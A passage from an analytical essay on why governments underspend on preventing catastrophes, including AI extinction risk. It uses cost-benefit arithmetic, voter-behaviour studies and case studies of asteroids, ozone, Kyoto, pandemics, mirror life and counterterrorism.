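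Many longtermists answer that we live in a "time of perils" that will end. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is again worth a full century. Thorstad examines the usual reasons for expecting such a drop, including growing wisdom, greater wealth and settlements on other planets, and finds them unconvincing. The drop is possible, but risk would have to stay low for thousands of years to produce the astronomical numbers, and nobody can show that it would.

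Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that preventing near-term extinction may mostly lead to futures only slightly better than extinction, and hardly raise the chance of vast ones. A commenter replied with the case of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island, who can expect to live for decades if she survives a dangerous week at sea. Whether humanity is in a similar position depends on how much risk it would face later.

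None of this weakens a case based on people now alive. A catastrophe this decade would cut their lives short whether humanity could otherwise have lasted five centuries or a million years. The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley claim is also much larger than the minute probabilities Bostrom multiplied by vast numbers of future lives.

### Rules for deciding without a reliable probability

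One alternative is the maximin rule, under which regulators choose the option whose worst case is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it appeals to anyone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) argues that it is generally a terrible rule for regulators, because eliminating one remote danger can cost more than it is worth or create other dangers. He sees a place for it when regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic, and also when the probability distribution has fat tails. Even then, he is cautious if avoiding the worst case means very high costs or giving up very large gains. He calls the chance of an extraordinary benefit from a new technology a "miracle", the opposite of a worst case.

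Advanced AI could bring either. Maximin is also hard to apply to the options governments have. Safety research lowers the chance of extinction without ruling it out, so its worst case is the same as that of doing nothing, and maximin gives no reason to prefer it. A permanent ban might rule out extinction by AI if every country obeyed it, but an engineered pathogen could still cause extinction, perhaps one that AI could have helped to stop. If extinction is the worst case of every option, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. It works best for choices like Posner's collider, where not running the machine removes the danger and the cost of stopping is known.

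Another option is Posner's inverse method, which divides yearly spending by the loss at stake. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent at most $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020:

$50 million ÷ $2.3 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 46 million a year

This counts only American lives, at $7 million each. In 2022, superforecasters, who were among the least worried forecasters, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, or about 1 in 93,000 a year. By Posner's reasoning, the world was spending as if the risk were 1/500 of that.

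Parson objected that the method ignores what the money achieves. The calculation still works if its result is read as the reduction in risk that would justify the spending, rather than as the risk itself. Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety, roughly $700 million a year, would be worthwhile for the United States if it lowered each American's yearly risk of death by 1 in 3.3 million. If the risk of extinction by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, the spending would have to remove about 1/160 of the risk using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1/1,300 using the experts' estimate of 3%.

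## Why do governments spend less than the calculations support?

Shulman and Thornley estimate that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in one of every thousand possible worlds. If the risk over the decade is 1.85%, about 981 of the others would have had no catastrophe even without the package, and 17 or 18 have one despite it. The government pays in all thousand worlds, but in the one where the package saves billions of lives, nobody can tell that it did, because that world looks just like the 981 where it made no difference.

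Governments know how much prevention will cost and when they will have to pay for it, and the spending can be traced to the officials who approved it. If prevention works, the disaster doesn't happen, so those officials get no credit.

### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

Natural disasters are common enough to show how voters treat prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares county votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the three years before each election. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending covered flood defences, firefighter training and hurricane planning. The study compares each county with itself over time and removes national swings, so the result doesn't depend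 on some counties being permanently Republican or prone to flooding.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending gained the party no detectable votes.

The preparedness money was nevertheless well spent. A 1% increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%:

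0.105% × $47 billion of damage = $49.4 million saved

1% × $670 million of preparedness spending = $6.7 million spent

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.40 saved per dollar

From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 once later years are counted, allowing for interest and wear. The margin of error runs from roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would be a good return. They also estimate that spending another $1 per person on preparedness before the 2000 election would have left the country about $4 billion better off. They add that the next project would probably achieve less than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

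Fear of blame could still give a government a reason to prepare, although an extinction would leave no voters to blame it. Even for smaller disasters, Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign that the damage itself cost the president's party votes. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 may have been an exception. The Republicans lost heavily in the next two elections despite $94.8 billion in relief, perhaps because most news coverage focused on the bungled early response.

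Voters may care more about preparedness than their votes suggest. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who conclude that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. It is easy to tell a researcher that preparedness matters, and people who say so may not vote accordingly, but there is some evidence that preparedness spending can win votes. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local leaders and businesses in the work. Compared with 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere in 2000. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme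 in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where the programme may have helped to limit the damage.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a safety rule costs each of ten companies $100 million a year and is worth $5 billion a year to the public. Its benefit-cost ratio is 5. Each company has good reason to fight the rule and has to coordinate with only nine others. Each of 330 million Americans gains about $15 a year, which hardly justifies the time it takes to write to a senator.

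The economist Mancur Olson explained the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Most members of a large group leave the work of winning a shared benefit to others, because they get the benefit whether or not they help. Small groups with a lot at stake organize much more easily. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later used this idea to explain which regulations pass. If a few firms bear the costs and everybody shares the benefits, he expected a law to pass only when a "policy entrepreneur" rouses the public, often with the help of a scandal.

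One of his examples was car safety. Nearly 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Ralph Nader attacked the carmakers in a 1965 book. General Motors had private detectives follow Nader, and the resulting outcry helped bring in federal safety standards in 1966. Campaigners against extinction risks have no yearly death toll to point to.

This theory explains resistance to restrictions better than it explains low spending. Taxpayers would share the cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, while vaccine developers, laboratories and makers of protective equipment would receive much of the money. Wilson expected such programmes to do well because the recipients lobby for them and few taxpayers notice the cost. Grants for AI safety research also have recipients, but a rule that delays a new AI model imposes costs on companies that can afford to fight it.

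The public has little reason to campaign for the package, because in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case the benefits exceed the costs by $246 billion, or about $75 a year for each American.

Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern among voters, who rewarded relief that individuals received directly but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending they received directly. Presidents also appear to direct relief to their supporters. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of its vote that had gone to the president's party. Preparedness spending followed no such pattern. Reducing extinction risk would be even less useful for rewarding supporters, because everyone would benefit, including people in countries that paid nothing.

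### Short terms and budget rules

Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year. At that rate, the chance of war is 1.5% during a president's four-year term and about 32% over a century. Rendall (2022) points out in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nobody acts, yet each government may leave the problem to its successors.

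Longer terms might not help much. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects don't win votes even when they start and finish within one presidential term, which suggests that politicians don't neglect preparedness only because its benefits arrive too late. Voters also did not respond much more to relief in the final year before an election than to relief over the previous three.

Budget rules also make it easier to fund disaster relief than prevention. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a US bill will cost, generally over ten years. Shulman and Thornley's wastewater network would count as more than $120 billion of spending, but the official forecast doesn't include the pandemic it might prevent, so the estimate would show no savings from preventing it. Congress can also exempt spending from the usual limits by designating it as an emergency. Preparedness money normally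 has to come out of another programme's budget, but relief money designated this way doesn't.

Cost-benefit analysis does little to correct this. Agencies must weigh costs and benefits before issuing a major regulation, but Congress does not have to fund a programme whose benefits exceed its costs. It is hard to tell how much these rules matter by themselves, because politicians who only followed voters' preferences would also spend far more on relief than on preparedness.

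### Risks that nobody has experienced

In a "tragedy of the commons", people ruin something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. They can see the fish disappearing, though, and may learn to agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different problem with rare catastrophes, which give people no such experience to learn from. He names three causes of neglect:

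- **Unavailability.** People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction.
- **Mass numbing.** Concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of lawsuits or punishment does little to discourage a disaster that might destroy the courts along with everyone else.

Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty about the risk.

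Attention to a danger fades even among people who have lived through a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Katrina also alarmed people far away. Experts had called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" months before the hurricane, but Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control only after it, with 64% in favour. Ordinary disasters don't seem to have this effect. Healy and Malhotra found that damage in a county did not predict how much the government then spent on preparedness there.

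### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. People who choose the second difference judge extinction uniquely bad, because they consider losing the last fifth of humanity, and everyone who might come later, worse than the deaths of the first four fifths.

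| Share who judged extinction uniquely bad | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Reminded to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Told that survivors would have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

People seem to focus on the victims unless prompted to think about the future. When asked about zebras instead of humans, 44% of the British group judged extinction uniquely bad.

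Schubert and colleagues suggest that governments may spend so little partly because people don't see extinction as uniquely bad. That explains why longtermist arguments have limited appeal, but not why governments spend less than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Shulman and Thornley's calculation hardly depends on future generations, so people who don't see extinction as uniquely bad can still accept it in full.

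In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American respondent put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. Chinese respondents gave 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

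The same researchers got very different answers when they asked only about extinction. Sixty-three percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, and the median respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on it. That is nearly 80 times the share of US GDP that Shulman and Thornley's package would cost. Finance ministers have to consider what would be given up to fund such spending, and few respondents can have done so.

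Teaching people the arithmetic didn't change their priorities. Coleman and colleagues gave one group 10–15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Most learned the method, but the group gave extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did, and its median estimate of extinction's likelihood was lower (5% instead of 12%). In another experiment, people first said how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the likelihood they then required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they still didn't rank extinction higher against other issues.

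Governments fund many programmes that voters don't consider a top priority, and one that costs 0.14% of GDP could be among them. Low public priority is a much bigger obstacle to measures that would noticeably reduce people's incomes or the money available for healthcare.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people may spend less on prevention, rather than more, as they come to believe the danger is greater. A risk of extinction gives people more reason to prefer a smaller benefit now to a larger one later, because they might not live to enjoy the later one.

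In their model, a person faces a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance M that humanity dies out. The weight she gives to consumption t years from now is her chance of being alive to enjoy it:

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

For small risks, this is nearly the same as discounting the future at a rate of m + M. People who care about their descendants can partly disregard m, because their children will enjoy the consumption they miss. If births exactly replace deaths and people value their descendants' consumption as much as their own, m drops out completely, but M remains because extinction would also kill their descendants. A higher M therefore makes everyone more impatient, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that it weakens the incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

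But M is fixed in their model, so nobody in the model can spend money to lower it. They concede an exception if people believe that a particular measure would work. This is a large exception, since the purpose of the spending is to lower the risk.

The table applies the same formula to spending that does lower the risk. It assumes a person has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, so without any extinction risk she could expect to live about 40 more years.

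| What the spending buys | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in 30 years, with no effect on the risk | worth $45 today | $35 | $2 |
| 0.1 points off this year's risk | 14 days of life | 10 days | 3 days |
| A tenth off this year's risk | 1 day | 10 days | 29 days |
| A tenth off the risk in every year | 53 days | 303 days | 258 days |

The paradox holds for investments that don't change the risk, such as a railway or a pension (top row). It also holds for a fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points, because people at higher risk can expect fewer remaining years of life. It reverses if a measure removes a given share of the risk, because the same share is a larger reduction when the risk is higher. For a permanent cut, the benefit starts to fall again only above a yearly risk of roughly 2.6%, more than ten times what Toby Ord's estimates imply.

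For people who count every later generation equally, the paradox holds even if the cut in risk is proportional and permanent. Cutting the risk by a tenth adds 111 years to humanity's expected 1,000 if the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 11 years to an expected 100 if the risk is 1% a year. Thorstad's argument about surviving one dangerous century also relies on the expected future being shorter when the annual risk is higher.

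The effect is also small at the levels of risk that most forecasters consider plausible. Ord's estimate of a 17% risk of catastrophe over a century is about 0.2% a year. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically discount the future at around 5% a year. Adding the 0.2% reduces the present value of $100 in thirty years from $23 to $22. Growiec and Prettner also observe that governments behave as though the risk of extinction were close to zero. If so, impatience caused by that risk can't explain why governments spend so little now.

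### Reasonable doubt

Governments may also spend little because officials doubt that the risk is large or that the proposed remedy works. Low spending could then be the right decision, rather than a failure by voters, lobbies or institutions, as the explanations so far suggest. The case for Shulman and Thornley's package rests on their own judgement of its effect. A minister has reason to suspect that such estimates are too high, because people who overestimate what a measure would achieve are the most likely to campaign for it.

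Voters can have similar doubts. In a 2019 model, Gailmard and Patty showed that voters who are unsure whether prevention works may reward relief instead, even if they would prefer effective prevention. Voters can easily see that a relief cheque has arrived, but it is much harder for them to know whether a levee was needed. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans think humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but point out that many of these people may expect the effect to be too small to justify much spending, or doubt that anyone can tell which measures would work.

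Politics evidently keeps spending on prevention down even when the evidence for it is good. Floods and hurricanes happen often, engineers know how to limit the damage, and preparedness returned many times its cost, so doubt is a weak excuse for neglecting it. Yet the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

With AI, neither the risk nor the effect of the remedies has been measured in this way, so doubt is much more reasonable. How far that doubt justifies inaction depends on how much a remedy costs. Safety research costs so little that it passes a cost-benefit test even at the superforecasters' estimates, so an official who rejects it must think it would achieve almost nothing or do harm. A long delay to advanced AI usually fails the test at those estimates, so a government's refusal to impose one is consistent with the calculation.

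An official who takes the risk seriously but doubts the remedy can also pay for a small trial and an independent evaluation before deciding on the full programme. If the official refuses even that, doubt about the remedy is a less convincing explanation.

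## When have governments paid to prevent a catastrophe that had not yet happened?

Governments have sometimes acted against disasters that nobody had experienced, for example by searching for dangerous asteroids and phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States has done much less about pandemics, even after Covid-19. After 2001, it spent far more on counterterrorism than would pass the usual cost-benefit tests. Scientists themselves proposed giving up work on mirror life, a kind of bacterium that nobody has built.

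### Asteroids

In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal around 2011. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region, and one hits the Earth about every 30,000 years, according to figures collected by AI Impacts.

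NASA missed the second deadline. By April 2025 it had found only about 45% of these asteroids, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). To find the rest, NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones and ones that approach from the direction of the Sun.

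Repeated funding shortages made the telescope more expensive. In June 2022 NASA took back $33 million of the $143 million that Congress had given the project, SpaceNews reports. For 2023 the project needed $174 million and got $90 million. NASA had to revise its plans, which raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. The project has since kept to the new budget and may launch in late 2027.

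NASA's asteroid programme has faced these shortages despite public support. Six in ten Americans say that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% say the same about sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review and the NASA Office of Inspector General. But the programme competes for money with planetary missions, and many planetary scientists value exploration more. In May 2025 the office in charge of planetary defence had one full-time civil servant. Another NASA office drafted a study of its problems in 2023 but never released it, because it expected senior managers to object.

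NASA has also tested a way of deflecting an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which cost about $325 million, crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The collision shortened each orbit by about half an hour. No other deflection method has been tested on an asteroid.

The search for the largest asteroids was clearly worth the money, on Newberry's figures. The case for NEO Surveyor is less certain. Suppose that it raises the share of 140-metre asteroids found from 45% to 90%. The chance that one of the newly found asteroids would hit the Earth within a century is:

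45% × 100 ÷ 30,000 = 0.15%

$1.6 billion ÷ 0.15% ≈ $1.1 trillion

The telescope therefore pays for itself if an average impact would do at least $1.1 trillion of damage, equivalent to about 150,000 deaths at $7 million each. Discounting at 3% would roughly triple the damage required, and both figures depend on finding an asteroid being enough to stop it. A direct hit on a large city could kill far more than 150,000 people, but most impacts would be in the ocean or on thinly populated land. Only about one in fifty would be on US territory, so the telescope would probably not be worth its cost if only American lives counted.

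The United States pays to search for dangerous asteroids even though most of the people this protects live in other countries. One reason may be that the search costs little. NASA's planetary defence budget was $135.5 million in 2023, or about 40 cents per American, and the search doesn't require any industry to give up a product.

Congress has recently protected NASA's asteroid work from cuts. For the 2026 budget year, the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24% and its science funding by 47%. Congress rejected almost all of these cuts, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate (Kiraly 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The administration then proposed similar cuts for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee rejected those too, and its bill includes at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA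 in FY2027*. The bill also includes $20 million for a spacecraft to study Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. The administration had wanted to cancel that mission.

In November 2026 a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, slightly more than the House committee's $24.4 billion (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final budget. However, the inspector general found that planned spending on planetary defence drops sharply after 2027, leaving no money for new missions after NEO Surveyor.

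### The ozone layer and the climate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, argued that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The main danger to people was skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, and later agreed to end it. Emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals have fallen by more than 95%.

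In 1997 negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a treaty to limit rich countries' greenhouse gases. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that what each treaty would cost Americans, and what they would gain, largely explains the different outcomes. He uses these estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto:

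| Treaty | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 170 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 65 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | 0.04 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | 0 |

The Montreal benefits are estimates by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which expected ozone loss to cause more than five million skin cancer deaths in the United States by 2165. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate, based on a Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs. This worldwide benefit is less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. Much of the difference arises because the worldwide estimate stops in 2060, and the EPA also used a relatively low discount rate. The benefits far exceed the costs on either estimate, with a ratio of nearly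 5 on the worldwide figures.

Kyoto's benefits look small because the treaty would have done little to slow warming. One estimate put the reduction at 0.03°C by 2100, partly because China, India and other developing countries had no limits on their emissions. The cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits to emit greenhouse gases. Even the lowest cost is more than seven times the $12 billion benefit.

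This comparison probably makes Kyoto look worse than it was. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower discount rate or a risk of abrupt warming could make greenhouse gas cuts much more valuable. Kyoto might also have led to stronger treaties, as Montreal did.

The Senate voted 95–0 in 1997, before the Kyoto meeting, against any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries. Senators can't have relied on the Kyoto figures, which come from a book that the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published in 2000. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the costs and benefits, which is plausible but hard to test. Published estimates of the cost to households also varied widely. An early analysis by the Clinton administration estimated that a family's yearly energy bill would rise by $70 to $110, while an industry-funded study estimated a total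 cost of $2,700 per household.

Other countries' behaviour fits Sunstein's explanation fairly well. Britain exported CFCs and resisted strict limits on them, but it supported Kyoto, which required it to cut emissions to 8% below their 1990 level when they were already 5% below. Germany had the same target, and its emissions had already fallen by 10% after East German industry collapsed. Russia's emissions were 30% below its limit, so it could expect to make money by selling permits.

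Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how much harder climate change is to address, because far more activities cause it and the remedies require much deeper changes. This is a fair objection to treating the treaties as a controlled comparison, but the added difficulty also helps explain why Kyoto would have cost more.

### The manufacturers' change of mind

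At first, the companies that made CFCs fought regulation. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". Consumers were easier to persuade, perhaps because they could give up spray cans with little trouble, and they quickly cut their purchases by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays, at little cost.

The ban gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from an international agreement. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, after progress in developing substitutes, DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions. Sunstein says DuPont's reasons remain unclear. The company may have worried about its reputation, and CFCs were not especially profitable. It may also have expected to sell substitutes abroad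 if other countries had to stop using CFCs. Imperial Chemical Industries, the main British producer, supported strict limits only later, once it too saw a market for substitutes.

The Reagan administration was still divided. The White House budget office doubted that strong controls were justified, while the EPA wanted them. According to one senior participant, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers greatly helped the case for controls, because it found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Senate had voted 80–2 for aggressive action in 1987, and it later ratified the treaty unanimously.

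This case suggests that a cost-benefit study can affect a decision, at least when the result is lopsided and the main producer isn't fighting regulation. The American spray-can ban came before the substitutes and probably helped to bring them about, so the case doesn't show that governments should wait for substitutes before they regulate.

### Pandemics after Covid-19

In March 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, or about $17.6 billion a year, roughly $53 per American. By the reasoning Shulman and Thornley applied to their own biological measures, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another Covid-19 from 1% to 0.89%. An even smaller reduction may be enough, because the calculation uses a $16 trillion estimate of Covid-19's cost that was based on 625,000 American deaths. Shulman and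 Thornley point out that the confirmed number has since passed 1.2 million.

Congress didn't enact the request. In December 2022 it gave roughly $3 billion for one year to the main federal programmes for stockpiling medical supplies, developing vaccines and treatments, and preparing for pandemic flu. It also created a White House office to coordinate preparedness. The administration asked for a smaller sum, $20 billion, in each of its next two budgets and didn't get that either.

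Federal support has since become less certain. In August 2025 the Trump administration began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type many countries used against Covid-19. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. By early 2026 Congress still had not created a multi-year preparedness fund on the scale Biden requested, and preparedness programmes still depended on yearly budgets.

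Congress had provided about $4.6 trillion for Covid-19 relief and recovery, and the rejected request was less than 2% of that. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparedness.

Two of the other explanations for low spending don't fit this case well. People could easily imagine a pandemic in 2022, and Wilson's theory suggests that paying vaccine makers and laboratories should have made the programme easier to pass. Congress may have been less willing to fund the request because it was also arguing about money for current Covid-19 vaccines and treatments, and because public health had become a partisan issue.

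A smaller request had succeeded when the danger was less familiar. In 2005, as a deadly strain of bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion over two years. It is hard to say whether the request succeeded because of its size, the politics or the timing, but it shows that Congress can pay to prepare for a pandemic before one arrives.

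### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA contains a right-handed sugar. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has built one, and researchers think it would take at least a decade.

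In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems often recognize microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, it might spread widely and prove impossible to remove. The group, which included researchers who had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, called on funders not to support such work unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

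Nobody has put a convincing probability on a catastrophe from mirror bacteria, and proving the danger in a laboratory would require making the organism. But little would be lost by stopping the work now, because no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and no patients would lose a treatment. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making anything alive. A ban now would cost much less than one imposed after an industry had grown up around the technology.

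Scientists held further meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. However, no treaty deals specifically with mirror organisms. Scientists disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins, could make useful drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Stopping before the ribosome would mean giving up those potential drugs as well as the bacterium.

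Restraint in building mirror cells has so far come mainly from scientists, with little government money or law behind it. It has also been easy, because nobody has been close to making one. Whether it holds will become clearer once scientists are close to being able to.

### Counterterrorism after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Over the next decade, the United States increased its spending on domestic security by more than $1 trillion in total, not counting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart found in their 2011 book *Terror, Security, and Money* that this spending far exceeded what cost-benefit analysis would support.

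By the end of the decade, the increase came to about $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart considered attacks like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in New York in 2010, which they thought might have done $100 million of damage. If the extra measures reduced losses from terrorism by 45%, the number of such attacks needed each year to justify the spending is:

$75 billion ÷ (45% × $100 million) ≈ 1,667

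That is more than four attacks a day. The threshold is much lower for larger attacks. If another September 11 would cost $200 billion, the extra spending would break even by preventing one about every 14 months. If a terrorist nuclear bomb in a city would do $5 trillion of damage, the spending would break even by preventing an attack that otherwise had about a 3.3% chance of happening each year.

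The risk of nuclear terrorism is the best defence of the spending, but much of the money went on measures such as airport screening and guarding buildings, which would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. A 3.3% yearly chance would also mean about a one-in-four chance of nuclear terrorism in a decade. Mueller and Stewart allowed for the possibility that so few attacks happened because the spending worked. They asked how many attacks there would have been without it, and the number needed to justify the spending is implausibly high.

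Most of this money was meant to prevent future attacks, including some worse than any that had occurred, though the spending was partly a reaction to September 11. The extra $75 billion a year was nearly twice the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package. The United States could evidently afford prevention on that scale, and voters did not stop the spending.

### Comparing the cases

Kyoto has its own row in this table because it is the main comparison for the ozone case. All costs and benefits are for the United States unless otherwise noted.

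| Danger | Cost | Estimated benefit | Who pays | Substitute | How visible it was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $0.14 billion in 2023 | High for the first search, uncertain for NEO Surveyor | Taxpayers | None needed | Close approaches and small impacts | First goal met late, second missed |
| Ozone loss (Montreal) | $21 billion in total | $3,575 billion | Makers and users of CFCs | Yes, partly because of earlier rules | Ozone hole, skin cancer | Treaty adopted and strengthened |
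| Climate change (Kyoto) | $325 billion in total | $12 billion | Energy users | Few cheap ones in 1997 | Gradual | Never ratified |
| Pandemics | $17.6 billion a year requested | Exceeds the cost if yearly risk falls by 0.11 points | Taxpayers | None needed | Over 1.2 million American deaths | Request not enacted |
| Mirror life | Very low so far, worldwide | No reliable estimate | A few researchers | Yes, for most uses | Known only from theory | Voluntary restraint, no specific treaty |
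| Terrorism | $75 billion a year extra | Probably far below the cost | Taxpayers and travellers | None needed | September 11 | Spending adopted and kept up |

The pandemic request failed in Congress despite a good benefit-cost ratio, while counterterrorism spending went ahead despite a poor one. Cost-benefit analysis seems to have mattered most for ozone, where the estimated benefits far exceeded the costs and the companies that stood to lose had other products to sell.

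Visible damage doesn't explain the outcomes by itself either. The ozone hole helped bring about a treaty and September 11 led to a huge rise in spending, but Covid-19 killed about 400 times as many Americans as September 11 and didn't produce the preparedness programme. Terrorism may have been different because the enemies were human and politicians expected to be blamed if another attack succeeded. Scientists called for restraint on mirror life when it had caused no visible damage, though they had little to lose by giving it up.

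Low cost helped in the cases where people acted before a disaster. The asteroid search cost each American less than a dollar a year, CFCs had substitutes, and mirror bacteria had no commercial market. But NASA still missed the deadline for its second asteroid search goal, and Congress found $53 per American too much to spend on guarding against another pandemic. The one very expensive programme that went ahead followed an attack. None of these cases shows a government accepting large, lasting losses to prevent a kind of disaster that had never happened.

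Five chosen cases can't establish what causes governments to act. Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from two treaties, and adding four more cases doesn't solve that problem. In the ozone case, a vivid discovery, progress on substitutes, a favourable study and DuPont's change of position all came within about two years, so nobody can tell which of them was essential. The cases are also well known, and a danger that everyone ignored would be less likely to appear in the table. A better test would take every serious warning that scientific bodies issued over several decades and compare those that governments acted on with those they did not.

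## What changes when rival countries and companies can go ahead anyway?

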